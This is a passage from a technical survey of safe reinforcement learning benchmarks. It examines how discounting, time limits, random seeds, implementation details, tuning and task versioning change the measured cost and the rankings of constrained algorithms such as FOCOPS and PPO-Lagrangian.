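This cost is well within the limit, although the robot sprints for half of the episode. If it sprinted first and slowed down afterwards, its average speed would be the same, but the cost would be about 597, almost four times the limit. After a slow first half, the robot would need to run at more than 80 m/s to exceed the limit.

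An agent probably wouldn't learn to exploit this deliberately. HalfCheetah's standard observations don't include a clock, so its policy can't distinguish step 100 from step 600. FOCOPS also updates the policy using data from the whole episode, so it still penalizes late speeding. But it sets the weight on cost by comparing the discounted total with the limit, and late speeding hardly changes that total. A gait that happens to get faster over time could therefore still pass.

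If each unsafe step has a cost of 1, the discounted total cannot exceed 100 at $\gamma = 0.99$. A discounted cost limit of 25 would allow about 250 unsafe steps out of 1,000 if the agent spread them evenly, ten times as many as an undiscounted limit of 25. An agent that stayed under the speed limit for the first 138 steps could break it on all of the remaining 862 and still meet the discounted cost limit. A cost limit of 400, which some undiscounted speed experiments use, would have no effect on the discounted total.

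An advantage of discounting is that late falls barely affect the total cost. The Hopper that speeds on 5% of its steps has a discounted cost of about 4.9 if it falls at step 400 and about 5.0 if it survives. Early falls still matter, and they can affect the limit itself. For Humanoid, Zhang and colleagues set the limit at 20.14, half the discounted cost of an unconstrained PPO agent, so that agent's cost was about 40. It would have this cost if it moved at about 0.4 m/s and stayed up for the whole episode, or if it moved at about 1 m/s and fell after 50 steps. Readers can't tell from the limit alone which speed it halves.

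#### Training on one total and reporting another

Papers often define the constraint with discounted cost and then report undiscounted cost. Chow and colleagues, Eckel and colleagues, and *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* all use a discounted sum in the formal problem. Eckel and colleagues report the undiscounted sum of costs per episode for their trained agents.

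CRAX has the same mismatch and adds a third quantity, a per-step limit of $d/T$, where $d$ is the cost limit and $T$ is the episode length. The library uses this per-step limit to adjust the weight on cost during training. With a cost limit of 25 and episodes of 1,000 steps, it is 0.025.

Checking the average cost per step is the same as checking the undiscounted total if the robot never falls, but the two checks can conflict if it does. Suppose the Hopper that speeds on 5% of its steps falls at step 400. If the library averages cost over only the steps the robot took, the Hopper's cost per step is 0.05, twice the limit. Training would keep raising the weight on cost, even though the robot would count as safe in the final results. Training would then be stricter than scoring, which is arguably sensible.

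### Time limits and real endings

An episode can end because the robot falls or because time runs out. Software often treats these endings the same way, but Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) showed in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* that they affect learning differently.

Most of the algorithms discussed so far train a critic, a neural network that predicts the discounted reward an agent will collect from a given state onwards. In the simplest version, the training target $y$ after each step is

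$$y = \begin{cases} r & \text{if the episode truly ended, for example in a fall} \\ r + \gamma\, \hat{v}(s') & \text{otherwise, including at the time limit} \end{cases}$$

Here $r$ is the reward for the step and $\hat{v}(s')$ is the critic's prediction for the next state. Using a prediction as part of the target is called bootstrapping. After a fall there is no further reward, so the target is $r$ alone. Pardo and colleagues point out that many programs also use $r$ alone when the episode reaches its time limit. The target for a robot running well at step 1,000 then includes no future reward, while the target for the same posture at step 500 is high. The critic's input doesn't include the time, so it learns an average of the two targets.

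The right correction depends on whether the time limit is part of the task. If the agent must do as well as possible within a fixed period, Pardo and colleagues recommend adding the remaining time to its observations. If the limit is only a convenience for training, they recommend continuing to bootstrap when the agent reaches it, as in the formula above.

They tested both corrections with PPO and ten seeds. Adding the remaining time to the agent's input improved results on several standard MuJoCo tasks, most of all without discounting, where ordinary PPO often became unstable. With $\gamma = 0.99$, ordinary PPO often kept up at first and then levelled off, as on Walker2d and Humanoid. As the robots improved, they reached the time limit more often, so the critic received more contradictory targets.

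On a version of Hopper with 300-step episodes, the agent that could observe the remaining time learned to throw itself forward just before the episode ended, which gained some extra distance. This is a good strategy in that task, but with longer episodes it would end the run early.

To study tasks without a natural end, Pardo and colleagues trained agents on Hopper and Walker2d in episodes of 300 steps and tested them for up to a million. Agents that bootstrapped at the time limit did much better than those trained with ordinary PPO. On Hopper, a bootstrapping agent trained on episodes of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours.

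The correction can also change conclusions about algorithms. Shangtong Zhang and Richard Sutton found that storing too much past experience can badly slow learning. Pardo and colleagues reproduced this result with 30 seeds in a simple grid, one of the original test environments. When they bootstrapped at the time limit, the agent learned much faster and the amount of stored experience made almost no difference.

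These experiments all concern reward, but the same reasoning applies to a critic that predicts cost. An agent that breaks the speed limit on every step has an expected discounted future cost of 100. If the program treats the time limit as a real ending, the correct prediction ten steps before it is only 9.6. When a fall ends the episode, the future cost is zero under the usual definition. A cost critic would therefore learn to rate the state just before a fall as one of the safest possible, unless the task assigns a cost to falling.

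### Three versions of Hopper

In *Can we hop in general?*, Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton (2024) tested how much such differences affect the ranking of algorithms. They compared two popular versions of Hopper, one from OpenAI Gym and one from the DeepMind Control Suite, another collection of MuJoCo tasks. In both, the robot has to hop forward without falling over.

| | OpenAI Gym | DeepMind Control |
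|---|---|---|
| Joints the agent controls | 3 | 4 |
| Reward per step | Bonus for staying upright, plus forward speed, minus a penalty for large torques | Between 0 and 1 |
| After a fall | Episode ends | Episode continues with no reward |

They chose four algorithms to represent different approaches. SAC learns directly from experience. MBPO (Model-Based Policy Optimization) and ALM (Aligned Latent Models) also learn to predict how the environment will respond. DIAYN (Diversity Is All You Need) ignores reward and tries to learn a set of behaviours that are easy to tell apart. The original papers had tested all four on the Gym version.

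For the algorithms that use reward, Voelcker and colleagues ran 30 seeds on each version and on a third, Gym's Hopper without early termination. On the standard Gym task, the model-based methods MBPO and ALM did as well as SAC or better. On the DeepMind version, SAC did poorly, but MBPO and ALM earned no reward. A paper that used only one of these two versions would rank the methods differently depending on which it used.

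Early termination explains only part of this. Without it, MBPO did much worse on Gym's Hopper, while SAC and ALM earned about as much as before. The missing termination may therefore explain much of MBPO's failure on the DeepMind version, but it can't explain ALM's. In the Gym comparison, the robot and reward stayed the same, and MBPO had at least matched SAC with termination, so removing termination was apparently enough to put MBPO behind.

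DIAYN's results also differed, though the evidence is less systematic. In the original Gym experiments, it learned a variety of hopping movements. On the DeepMind version, the robot mostly moved into a distinctive pose within the first 50 to 100 steps and stayed there. A plausible explanation is that, without termination, lying on the ground in 20 different positions is an easy way to produce 20 distinguishable behaviours. But Voelcker and colleagues don't report running DIAYN on Gym's Hopper without termination, so the extra joint could also have contributed.

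The two standard versions of Hopper are different tasks, with different bodies, observations and rewards, so it isn't surprising that algorithms do better on one than on the other. Voelcker and colleagues acknowledge these differences but argue that they "should not matter to this degree". Researchers use Hopper as a stand-in for a wider class of problems, so an algorithm that does well on one hopping robot should be able to learn to control another.

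That reply is a reasonable criticism of how people use benchmarks, but it doesn't identify which difference changed the ranking. Tuning is another possible cause. Voelcker and colleagues kept each algorithm's published or default settings, and their choice of algorithms developed on Gym may have favoured the Gym version. They tried moderate tuning for MBPO and ALM on the DeepMind version without success. They also note that TD-MPC2, another model-based algorithm, does well on the DeepMind version, so the failures don't show that model-based methods can't solve the task.

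The study has no cost function or cost limit, so it can't show how early termination affects how safe algorithms rank. Researchers could test this with the same design by training several constrained algorithms on Hopper's speed-limit task with and without early termination, keeping everything else fixed, and reporting reward, cost and episode length for both settings.

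## How much of a changed ranking is due to the task

Two papers can rank the same algorithms differently even if they run exactly the same task. Training is partly random, research groups use different code, and some algorithms get more tuning than others. Any of these can reverse a ranking, so a reversal between papers with different task specifications doesn't show that the difference in specifications caused it.

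Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) did the founding study of these causes, *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*. They trained PPO, TRPO, DDPG and ACKTR (another method that limits how far one update can move the policy) on MuJoCo robots without any safety constraint, usually changing one thing at a time. Most of their results are averages over five runs.

### Chance differences between runs

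Henderson and colleagues trained TRPO on HalfCheetah ten times, changing only the random seed, and averaged the runs in two groups of five. The two average learning curves differed significantly (p = 0.0016). Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, some much more uneven than others, so the experiment shows that five seeds can mislead but not how often they do. In another of their comparisons, ACKTR beat DDPG on Walker2d by 44%, but the 95% confidence interval for that difference ran from −81% to 112%.

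In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) trained five algorithms 100 times each on Atari 100k, a set of 26 video games in which the agent gets only two to three hours of play per game. They drew small random groups from the 100 runs to see what a paper with fewer runs might have reported. Most papers use three to ten. It took about 25 runs to reliably detect a 25% improvement in the median score across games, which is the usual summary score, and about 100 runs to detect a 10% improvement. The published order of two of the algorithms, DER and OTR, may be wrong.

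Those numbers apply to a median over 26 games and don't carry over directly to a single robot. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, examined tasks individually, using 100 runs each of PPO and SAC on 59 simulated control problems. Only about 32% of the results showed no significant departure from a normal distribution in a standard test. Some distributions had two peaks, one for runs that learned the task and one for runs that didn't. On a pendulum swing-up task, 30% of PPO runs failed. At that failure rate, a group that trains three agents has a 34% chance of seeing no failures and concluding that PPO is reliable. With five agents the chance is 17%, and with ten it is 3%.

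Tomilin and colleagues found the same kind of false agreement in safe reinforcement learning. They trained every algorithm in CRAX with 20 seeds on all eight tasks at the easiest level, and calculated how the 95% confidence interval shrinks as seeds are added. On average, the margin of error was about 90% of the mean with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. If two algorithms have similar scores and each has a 22% margin, the margin for the difference between them is about 31%, so a 20% lead with five seeds is weak evidence that one is better.

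On two tasks, the interval was narrower at three seeds than at 20 because the first three runs happened to agree. The tasks were Reacher Reach, in which a robot arm reaches for a target among hazards, and Point Push, in which a simple robot pushes a block to a goal. Someone who had run only three seeds could not have known that the result was unreliable.

Tomilin and colleagues chose ten seeds for their main results because the intervals shrink slowly after five seeds. This is a reasonable use of computing time, but it leaves a margin of about 30% on the hardest tasks, compared with about 5% on the easiest. The leading safe methods often differ by less than 30%.

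Later work has confirmed the concern about seeds but revised the advice on statistics. Henderson and colleagues recommended significance tests. Agarwal and colleagues prefer confidence intervals, because a yes-or-no test can lead readers to treat "not significant" as "no difference". They also recommend replacing the median with the interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of all scores, which needs fewer runs. Tanaka and Mahmood point out that a confidence interval describes uncertainty about the average, so it shrinks with more runs even if individual runs often fail. They propose also reporting the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile. The confidence interval is the right tool for deciding which algorithm is better on average, but someone who plans to train a single agent for a real robot also needs to know how bad an unlucky run can be.

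### Code and tuning

More seeds don't help if the two groups are effectively running different algorithms under the same name. Henderson and colleagues compared three public implementations of TRPO with the same network size and other main settings. On HalfCheetah, the original code scored 1,939, the rllab version 834, and the OpenAI Baselines version 205. PPO scored 2,201 with the same network size, so a paper would report that PPO was about ten times better than TRPO if it used the Baselines version, but close to tied if it used the original code.

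Network size also affected the algorithms unevenly. PPO's HalfCheetah score fell from 2,201 to −1,180 when its policy network grew from two layers of 64 units to layers of 400 and 300. The original TRPO code's score barely changed (1,939 to 1,791), and DDPG's rose from 4,198 to 5,579. With the larger network, each PPO update moved the policy about 34 times as far, so PPO probably needed a smaller step size.

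They also multiplied DDPG's rewards by a constant. This doesn't change which policy is best, but on HalfCheetah the agent failed to learn when the constant was below 0.01. Reward scale can affect constrained algorithms in another way, through the weight on cost. If all rewards shrink to a tenth, the ideal weight does too, so a step size that suited the old weight may be far too large for the new one.

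#### PPO and TRPO with the same extras

*Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) identified some of the details that make implementations differ. The standard PPO code included nine techniques that the original PPO paper barely mentions or leaves out, such as rescaling rewards, normalising observations and gradually lowering the learning rate. The usual TRPO code lacked them. Engstrom and colleagues tested both algorithms with and without them, training at least 80 agents for each result.

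| Robot | PPO, no extras | TRPO, no extras | PPO with extras | TRPO with extras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 2,735 | 2,791 | 3,292 | 3,050 |
| Hopper | 2,142 | 2,043 | 2,513 | 2,466 |
| Humanoid | 674 | 586 | 806 | 1,030 |

Researchers had usually compared PPO with extras to TRPO without them, and in that comparison PPO wins on all three robots, by between 18% and 38%. When both have the extras, PPO's lead on Hopper falls to 2%, and TRPO wins on Humanoid by 28%. When neither has them, PPO wins on Humanoid by 15%. None of the four confidence intervals for Humanoid overlap, so the ranking reversal is well supported, even though the task didn't change.

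Tuning may account for part of a changed ranking. Engstrom and colleagues searched for the best combination of extras for TRPO but gave PPO the standard set. They also tested PPO without clipping, the rule that limits how much an update can gain by changing an action's probability. Many people considered this rule PPO's main innovation. With a tuned set of extras, PPO without clipping scored 831 on Humanoid, about the same as standard PPO.

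Giving every algorithm the same extras can also favour some algorithms over others. In *How to Make Deep RL Work in Practice*, Rao, Aljalbout and colleagues (2020) found that normalising observations helped TRPO on the harder tasks but made TD3, a successor to DDPG, perform worse.

OmniSafe compares three libraries on the speed-limit tasks. On four of the six robots, which of unconstrained PPO and unconstrained TRPO scores higher depends on the library. On HalfCheetah, PPO scores higher in Tianshou (6,299 to 4,256), but TRPO scores higher in Stable-Baselines3 (7,185 to 5,075). The standard deviations are as high as 3,651, so some of these reversals may be due to chance.

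#### One setting on Point Push

Tomilin and colleagues provide the clearest example from safe reinforcement learning. They took their default settings from Brax, a simulation library whose developers had tuned those settings for robots without safety constraints. To see how much the defaults mattered, Tomilin and colleagues varied one setting at a time and trained with three random seeds for each value. The table shows average rewards on the easiest level of Point Push.

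| Setting | PPO-Lagrangian | PPOPID | P3O | FOCOPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defaults | 25.3 | 31.4 | 34.0 | 50.3 |
| PPO clip range 0.1 instead of 0.3 | 81.2 | 81.4 | 82.1 | Doesn't use it |
| Exploration bonus 0.02 instead of 0.005 | 70.1 | 69.7 | 74.5 | 29.3 |

Lowering PPO's clip range from 0.3 to 0.1, which makes its clipping rule stricter, raised three methods' scores from between 25 and 34 to about 81, well above FOCOPS. Raising the exploration bonus also reversed the ranking, because it helped those three methods and hurt FOCOPS.

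In a longer set of runs, loosening FOCOPS's penalty for moving away from the old policy raised its reward from 52.8 to 71.2. That is still below 81, but nobody tried combinations of settings, so we don't know which method would win after equally thorough tuning. With the default settings used in the main results, FOCOPS scored 64.3 on this task and PPO-Lagrangian scored 26.6.

Three seeds are an especially weak basis for conclusions about Point Push, one of the tasks where three runs agreed by luck. But an increase of around 50 points in three related methods is hard to attribute to chance, and a clip range of 0.2 gave intermediate rewards of 67 to 75. The rule for "safe" also matters. At the lower clip range, a strict cost limit of 25 would disqualify PPOPID (25.1) and P3O (25.9) but not PPO-Lagrangian (24.9).

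### Reversals that the task did cause

Tasks can still matter. Henderson and colleagues also ran their four algorithms on four robots with the same code and default settings.

| Robot | DDPG | ACKTR | TRPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5,037 | 3,888 | 1,255 | 3,043 |
| Hopper | 1,632 | 2,546 | 2,965 | 2,715 |
| Walker2d | 1,582 | 2,285 | 3,072 | 2,926 |
| Swimmer | 31 | 50 | 214 | 107 |

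DDPG was the best algorithm on HalfCheetah and the worst on the other three robots, and TRPO's ranking was the reverse. Their confidence intervals don't overlap on any robot. A likely reason for the reversal is that DDPG explores by adding noise to its actions, which can knock over an unstable robot like Hopper, whereas HalfCheetah is stable.

Changing the robot alters the task much more than changing a speed threshold does, so the result doesn't show that typical specification drift would have the same effect. The comparison of Hopper versions by Voelcker and colleagues is closer to typical drift, since removing early termination was apparently enough to make one algorithm rank below another.

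A change in the scoring rule alone can also change a ranking. In the Atari study, Agarwal and colleagues found that the paper introducing the algorithm CURL had used a scoring method similar to reporting the highest score from several evaluations, while earlier work had used average scores at the end of training. The highest of several noisy scores is biased upward. With ten evaluations and normally distributed errors, it is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the true value. CURL had appeared to beat an older algorithm, DER, but when Agarwal and colleagues scored DER in CURL's way, it did far better than CURL's published result. Their own runs strongly suggest that DER is the better algorithm, so the difference in scoring rules seems to have reversed the ranking.

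### Orderings in different papers

The speed-limit tasks can be used to look for the same effect in safe reinforcement learning, because several sources report the same algorithms on the same six robots. The next table ranks four methods by average reward, from highest to lowest, in the FOCOPS paper and in OmniSafe's results. "PPO-L" and "TRPO-L" are the Lagrangian versions of PPO and TRPO. The rankings don't account for whether each method met its cost limit.

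| Robot | Zhang and colleagues | OmniSafe |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | FOCOPS, TRPO-L, CPO, PPO-L | PPO-L, FOCOPS, CPO, TRPO-L |
| HalfCheetah | TRPO-L, FOCOPS, CPO, PPO-L | FOCOPS, PPO-L, TRPO-L, CPO |
| Hopper | FOCOPS, PPO-L, CPO, TRPO-L | CPO, FOCOPS, TRPO-L, PPO-L |
| Humanoid | FOCOPS, TRPO-L, CPO, PPO-L | PPO-L, TRPO-L, FOCOPS, CPO |
| Swimmer | FOCOPS, PPO-L, TRPO-L, CPO | TRPO-L, CPO, PPO-L, FOCOPS |
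| Walker2d | FOCOPS, PPO-L, TRPO-L, CPO | TRPO-L, FOCOPS, PPO-L, CPO |

FOCOPS has the highest reward on five of the six robots in the paper that introduced it, but on only one in OmniSafe. PPO-Lagrangian is last on Ant, HalfCheetah and Humanoid in the FOCOPS paper and first or second on all three in OmniSafe. Four methods make six pairs on each robot, or 36 pairs in total. The order of the methods differs between the two sources in 21 of these pairs, compared with about 18 expected for two random rankings.

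Many of those disagreements are probably noise. On HalfCheetah, only 179 points separate the best and worst of the four methods in OmniSafe, and two of the methods have standard deviations of about 300. Other disagreements are too large to be noise. On Humanoid, Zhang and colleagues report 4,530 for FOCOPS and 471 for PPO-Lagrangian. In OmniSafe, PPO-Lagrangian scores higher, with 6,624 to FOCOPS's 6,489. That gap is small, but it is several times its standard error if the published spreads are standard deviations over the five seeds in the benchmark script.

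The Safety-Gymnasium paper by Ji and colleagues also ranks CPPO-PID above PPO-Lagrangian on HalfCheetah, while OmniSafe has PPO-Lagrangian ahead by 2,946 to 2,838. This disagreement is weak evidence of anything, because CPPO-PID's score in the Safety-Gymnasium paper doesn't fit either version of the task, and OmniSafe's gap is well within the noise.

No analysis of the published averages can separate the effect of the task from the effects of the code and the seeds, because all three changed at once. The task definitions differ in the cost function, the discounting and the limit. Zhang and colleagues wrote their own version of CPO and adapted public code for PPO and TRPO. They mostly kept the settings from the adapted code, apart from the caps on the cost weight. OmniSafe has its own implementations and defaults.

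Adding CRAX makes the task look like a less likely explanation, at least for Humanoid.

| Source | Cost of a step | Cost limit | Longest episode | PPO-Lagrangian | FOCOPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | The speed itself, discounted | 20.14 | 1,000 | 471 | 4,530 |
| OmniSafe | 1 above 1.41 m/s | 25 | 1,000 | 6,624 | 6,489 |
| Tomilin and colleagues | 1 above 1.41 m/s | 25 | 2,000 | 2,443 | 228 |

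FOCOPS is 2% behind PPO-Lagrangian in OmniSafe's results and 91% behind in those of Tomilin and colleagues, although both use the same speed threshold and cost limit. Tomilin and colleagues note that FOCOPS barely learned on this task. They had tested different settings on only three tasks, none of which involved a walking robot, so poor tuning is a plausible cause. The longer episodes, the simulator and the much larger training budget could also have contributed.

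### An experiment that could isolate the task

To find out whether a specification changes the ranking, researchers would have to run at least two algorithms under at least two specifications that differ in only one field, such as HalfCheetah with the old and new speed thresholds. They would keep everything else the same, including the code, the simulator and the number of training steps.

Tuning is the hardest part to hold constant. If researchers tune both algorithms under one specification and reuse the settings under the other, the ranking may reverse only because one algorithm's settings transferred badly. That is useful to know if people normally run the algorithms with default settings. To learn which algorithm is better suited to each task, researchers would have to tune both again under each specification, with the same number of trial runs. The final comparison should use new seeds,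 because the chosen settings probably scored a little higher by chance during tuning.

#### The interaction

The quantity to test is the interaction between algorithm and specification, which is the amount by which the gap between two algorithms changes when the specification changes. For algorithms $X$ and $Y$ under specifications 1 and 2, it is

$$I = (R_{X,1} - R_{Y,1}) - (R_{X,2} - R_{Y,2})$$

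where $R$ is the average reward in each case. The Humanoid speed results from Tomilin and colleagues at two speed limits can serve as an example.

| | 1.41 m/s | 1.06 m/s | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2,443 | 1,594 | −849 |
| P3O | 1,626 | 1,786 | +160 |
| PPO-Lagrangian's lead | +817 | −192 | −1,009 |

The lead fell by 1,009 under the stricter limit, so $I$ is 1,009. If the stricter limit had lowered both methods' rewards by 500 points, the lead would have stayed at 817 and the interaction would be zero. An interaction doesn't always mean a reversal. If the lead had fallen from 817 to 100, the interaction would still be large, but PPO-Lagrangian would lead under both limits. This can easily happen when a stricter limit lowers all rewards by a similar percentage, because the gaps between them also shrink. To establish a reversal, researchers also need to show that each algorithm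 has a clear lead under one of the specifications.

The published results have no confidence intervals, but we can work out how narrow they would have to be to support each conclusion. If all four averages had the same percentage margin of error, a difference in the speed limit's effect on the two methods would be clear at margins below about 27%, while P3O's lead at the stricter limit would be clear only below 8%. With ten seeds, margins in CRAX range from about 5% on the easiest tasks to 30% on the hardest. The speed limit may well have affected the two methods differently, but the data probably can't show that P3O is better at the stricter limit.

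#### How many seeds

Suppose rewards have a standard deviation of $s$ across seeds, and researchers train $n$ agents for each combination of algorithm and specification. The standard error is $s\sqrt{2/n}$ for the gap between two algorithms under one specification, and $2s/\sqrt{n}$ for the interaction, which is the change in that gap between two specifications. An effect has to be about 2.8 times its standard error for researchers to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% significance level.

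In OmniSafe's HalfCheetah results, $s$ is about 300 for both FOCOPS and PPO-Lagrangian. If one algorithm led by 200 points under the first specification and trailed by 200 under the second, the interaction would be 400, and detecting it would take about 18 seeds per combination. Detecting each 200-point lead separately would take about 36 seeds per combination, or 144 runs across the four combinations. The actual gap in OmniSafe is 19 points, which would take almost 4,000 seeds per combination to detect, so the result is better described as a tie.

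These formulas are only a guide, because rewards often don't follow a normal distribution. Researchers can instead estimate the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling their own runs, as Agarwal and colleagues recommend for average scores. They should also choose in advance which pairs of algorithms to compare, because eight algorithms make 28 pairs, and a few of those will probably appear to switch places by chance.

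The test has to cover cost as well as reward, because a reversal may depend on the rule for "safe".

Unconstrained PPO would be a useful control in any experiment that changes only the cost function or the limit, because its reward should differ only by chance. Runs with the same seeds should be nearly identical, although Agarwal and colleagues note that graphics processors can introduce some randomness even with a fixed seed. If PPO's average reward changes a lot, as it did between the speed limits in CRAX, the experiment is too noisy or something else has changed.

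Spoor and colleagues' comparison at two cost limits already follows much of this design, but it has ten seeds per combination and no control of this kind. Computing time is no longer a serious obstacle to more runs. Tomilin and colleagues report that training PPO for 500 million steps on Reacher Reach takes 13 minutes on one high-end graphics processor. At that speed, 144 runs would take about 31 hours, though walking robots are slower to simulate and tuning would add time.

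## Versioned task specifications and their limits

To compare two specifications in an experiment, researchers need a name for each one that other groups can look up. In reinforcement learning, they usually add a version number to the end of the task's name. This works well for settings in the environment code, but a safety task also depends on settings that each research group chooses for itself.

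### Version numbers in Gym and Gymnasium

In "Hopper-v4", "Hopper" is the task and "v4" is its version. *OpenAI Gym* (Brockman, Cheung and colleagues, 2016) guaranteed that any change to an environment would raise its version number, because results from before and after the change "would be incomparable". The Gymnasium library kept the system, but the paper *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a convention, not a guarantee.

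The MuJoCo robots have gone through six versions, which Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments* describes.

| Version | Main change |
|---|---|
| v0 | Original tasks from 2016 |
| v1 | Fixed several configuration errors |
| v2 | Moved to a newer release of mujoco-py |
| v3 | Let users modify the reward and, slightly, the robot |
| v4 | Replaced mujoco-py with MuJoCo's own Python package, and removed the option to modify the robot |
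| v5 | Fixed more bugs and added many more options |

Some of the v5 fixes changed the tasks themselves. Walker2d's left foot used to have a friction of 1.9 and its right foot 0.9, and both are now 1.9. Some robots also used to receive their bonus for staying upright even on the step when they fell. A fall normally ends the episode, so this added at most one bonus per episode, but the Farama Foundation reports that agents learn faster without it.

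Another fix corrected the positions in the simulator's `info` values, which in some tasks were one simulator step behind the robot. If a wrapper uses those positions to calculate speed and apply a speed limit, the upgrade could change the cost of a step where the speed is near the limit, even if the robot moves in the same way.

A version number identifies only a task's default settings. The Farama Foundation's own examples load a model of ANYmal, a real four-legged robot, into Ant-v5, then change the penalty for large actions and the range of heights that count as upright. A paper could therefore accurately report using Ant-v5 even if its experiments used a different robot and a different reward.

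Wrappers cause a similar problem because they can change a task without changing its name. Farama Foundation's *Release Notes* for Gymnasium proposed giving wrappers version numbers too, since their implementation details can affect how well agents perform. For years, the cost function of a speed-limit task was a private wrapper, so versioning wrappers would have covered the most important part of that task.

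### Mixed versions in Meta-World

Meta-World is a set of 50 simulated robot-arm tasks that researchers use to test whether one agent can learn many skills. At some point, new reward functions replaced the original ones without a new version number. In a task where the arm picks up an object and moves it to a goal, the highest reward per step fell from about 1,200 to 10.

In *Meta-World+*, McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025) found that papers had compared scores across the two versions. They reran several methods with both sets of rewards, using their own code and ten seeds. The table shows percentage success rates on a group of ten tasks. The published scores come from the paper that introduced MOORE, one of the methods.

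| Method | Published | Old rewards | New rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft Modularization | 71.8 | 71.4 | 84.9 |
| PaCo | 85.4 | 26.2 | 73.6 |
| MOORE | 88.7 | 61.4 | 83.2 |

In the published comparison, MOORE beats Soft Modularization by 17 points. But Soft Modularization's published score matches what it scores with the old rewards, while MOORE's is much closer to what it scores with the new ones. On the same rewards, Soft Modularization leads by 10 points with the old version and by about 2 with the new one.

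The three methods rank in the same order in both reruns, so changing the rewards didn't reverse their ranking. The misleading result came from comparing scores across versions. Differences in code probably also contributed, since PaCo's published score is 12 points above its better rerun. On the full set of 50 tasks, MOORE and Soft Modularization are roughly tied in both versions.

### The Atari precedent

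Researchers who train agents on Atari games had a similar problem years earlier. They share software, the Arcade Learning Environment, but it lets them choose many settings. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) found that hundreds of papers had used it with many different procedures and often compared their results anyway. Researchers made these comparisons partly because rerunning older methods under matching settings took a lot of computing time.

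They proposed a common protocol and published new baseline scores, so that later papers could compare against them without rerunning everything.

| Setting | How papers differed | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| End of a training episode | When the game is over, or when the player loses a life | When the game is over |
| Randomness | None, or one of several methods | Sticky actions |
| Amount of training | A fixed number of episodes or of video frames | A fixed number of frames, finishing the last episode |
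| Tuning | On all games, on each game separately, or on a few training games | On training games only |
| Available actions | Only those that matter in each game, or all 18 | All 18 |

With sticky actions, the game sometimes repeats the agent's previous action instead of the one it has just chosen. Without some randomness, an Atari game always responds to the same inputs in the same way, so an agent can get a high score by memorising a sequence of actions. The rule about frames matters because agents that learn quickly survive longer, so they would get more practice if every agent trained for the same number of episodes.

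#### How far researchers adopted it

Sticky actions spread fairly widely. *Dopamine* (2018), a software framework from Google, turned them on by default. In its experiments, they usually lowered scores, but an algorithm called Rainbow still beat the older DQN. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) used them in all its experiments, with a 25% chance of repeating the previous action, and gave agents all 18 actions. *Beyond The Rainbow* (2024) also used sticky actions by default.

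Adoption was far from complete, though. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) still used Atari as an example of inconsistent evaluation. The main experiments in *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) don't use sticky actions, although an appendix repeats them with sticky actions and reports slightly lower average scores.

Other recommendations were less widely adopted. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (Castro, 2025) found that most libraries still give agents a reduced set of actions by default. Losing a life ends the episode by default in CleanRL and Stable-Baselines3, but not in Dopamine and Gymnasium. This setting had a large effect on scores in Castro's experiments with DQN.

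Some researchers compromise by letting the game continue while the learning algorithm treats each lost life as the end of an episode. *Beyond The Rainbow* warns that results from this setting aren't comparable with others.

These examples suggest that default settings matter more than recommendations, though they don't show how many papers follow the protocol. Dopamine uses sticky actions by default, so researchers get them even if they haven't read Machado and colleagues. CleanRL defaults to the episode endings that Machado and colleagues advised against.

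### What a Safety-Gymnasium name fixes

Safety-Gymnasium uses the same naming system, so "SafetyHalfCheetahVelocity-v1" specifies much of a speed-limit task. The rest of the definition depends on the training program and the research group.

| Field | What determines it |
|---|---|
| Robot, observations and reward | The task version, which uses Gymnasium's v4 robots |
| Cost function | The task version: 1 if speed is strictly above the threshold, otherwise 0 |
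| Speed threshold | The task version: 3.2096 m/s |
| Episode length | The task version, unless the user overrides it |
| Cost limit | The training program |
| Discounting of cost | The training program |
| Training budget | The research group |
| Rule for calling a result safe | The research group |
| Physics engine and Gymnasium release | The library's installation file |

The installation file that Ji and colleagues published requires exactly MuJoCo 2.3.0 and Gymnasium 0.26.3, which helps reproducibility because everyone who follows it gets the same physics. But HalfCheetah-v5 needs at least MuJoCo 2.3.3, so nobody can switch to the newer robots without changing the file. SafetyWalker2dVelocity-v1 presumably still has the v4 model's mismatched feet, unless Ji and colleagues corrected them.

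The library also has its own version number, separate from its tasks' versions. According to the README, releases 1.1.0 and 1.2.0 were available only as manual downloads because they were too large for the Python Package Index. Two groups could therefore install different releases and see the same task name. The README describes changes only to the vision tasks and a separate group of robot tasks, so the choice of release probably doesn't affect the speed limits. A paper can avoid this doubt by giving both the library's version and the task's.

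A paper that reports a result on SafetyHalfCheetahVelocity-v1 therefore needs at least one more sentence to describe the setup and the safety criterion. It could state that the authors used release 1.2.0 with its required software, a cost limit of 25, undiscounted cost and 10 million training steps, and that they called a result safe if its mean cost was at most 25.

### Checking a copy of a task

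Version numbers don't help much when someone rebuilds a task in a different simulator, because the new code has its own bugs and physics. The Ant comparison by Tomilin and colleagues is a useful example of how to check such a copy. In both CRAX and Safety-Gymnasium, PPO-Lagrangian reached a reward near 3,000 and a cost around 25.

Before the test, CRAX's developers turned off its reward scaling and matched the episode lengths to make the scores comparable. They also listed the remaining differences. They call the result a sanity check and warn that scores on CRAX's navigation tasks aren't comparable with Safety-Gymnasium's, because they deliberately made CRAX's tasks harder.

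Anyone who ports a task could follow this procedure, but a test with one algorithm can miss important errors. The agreement on cost is especially weak evidence. PPO-Lagrangian keeps adjusting its weight on cost to steer the total towards the limit, so the total tends to end up near 25 whatever the cost function measures. A port with the wrong speed threshold could pass this part of the test.

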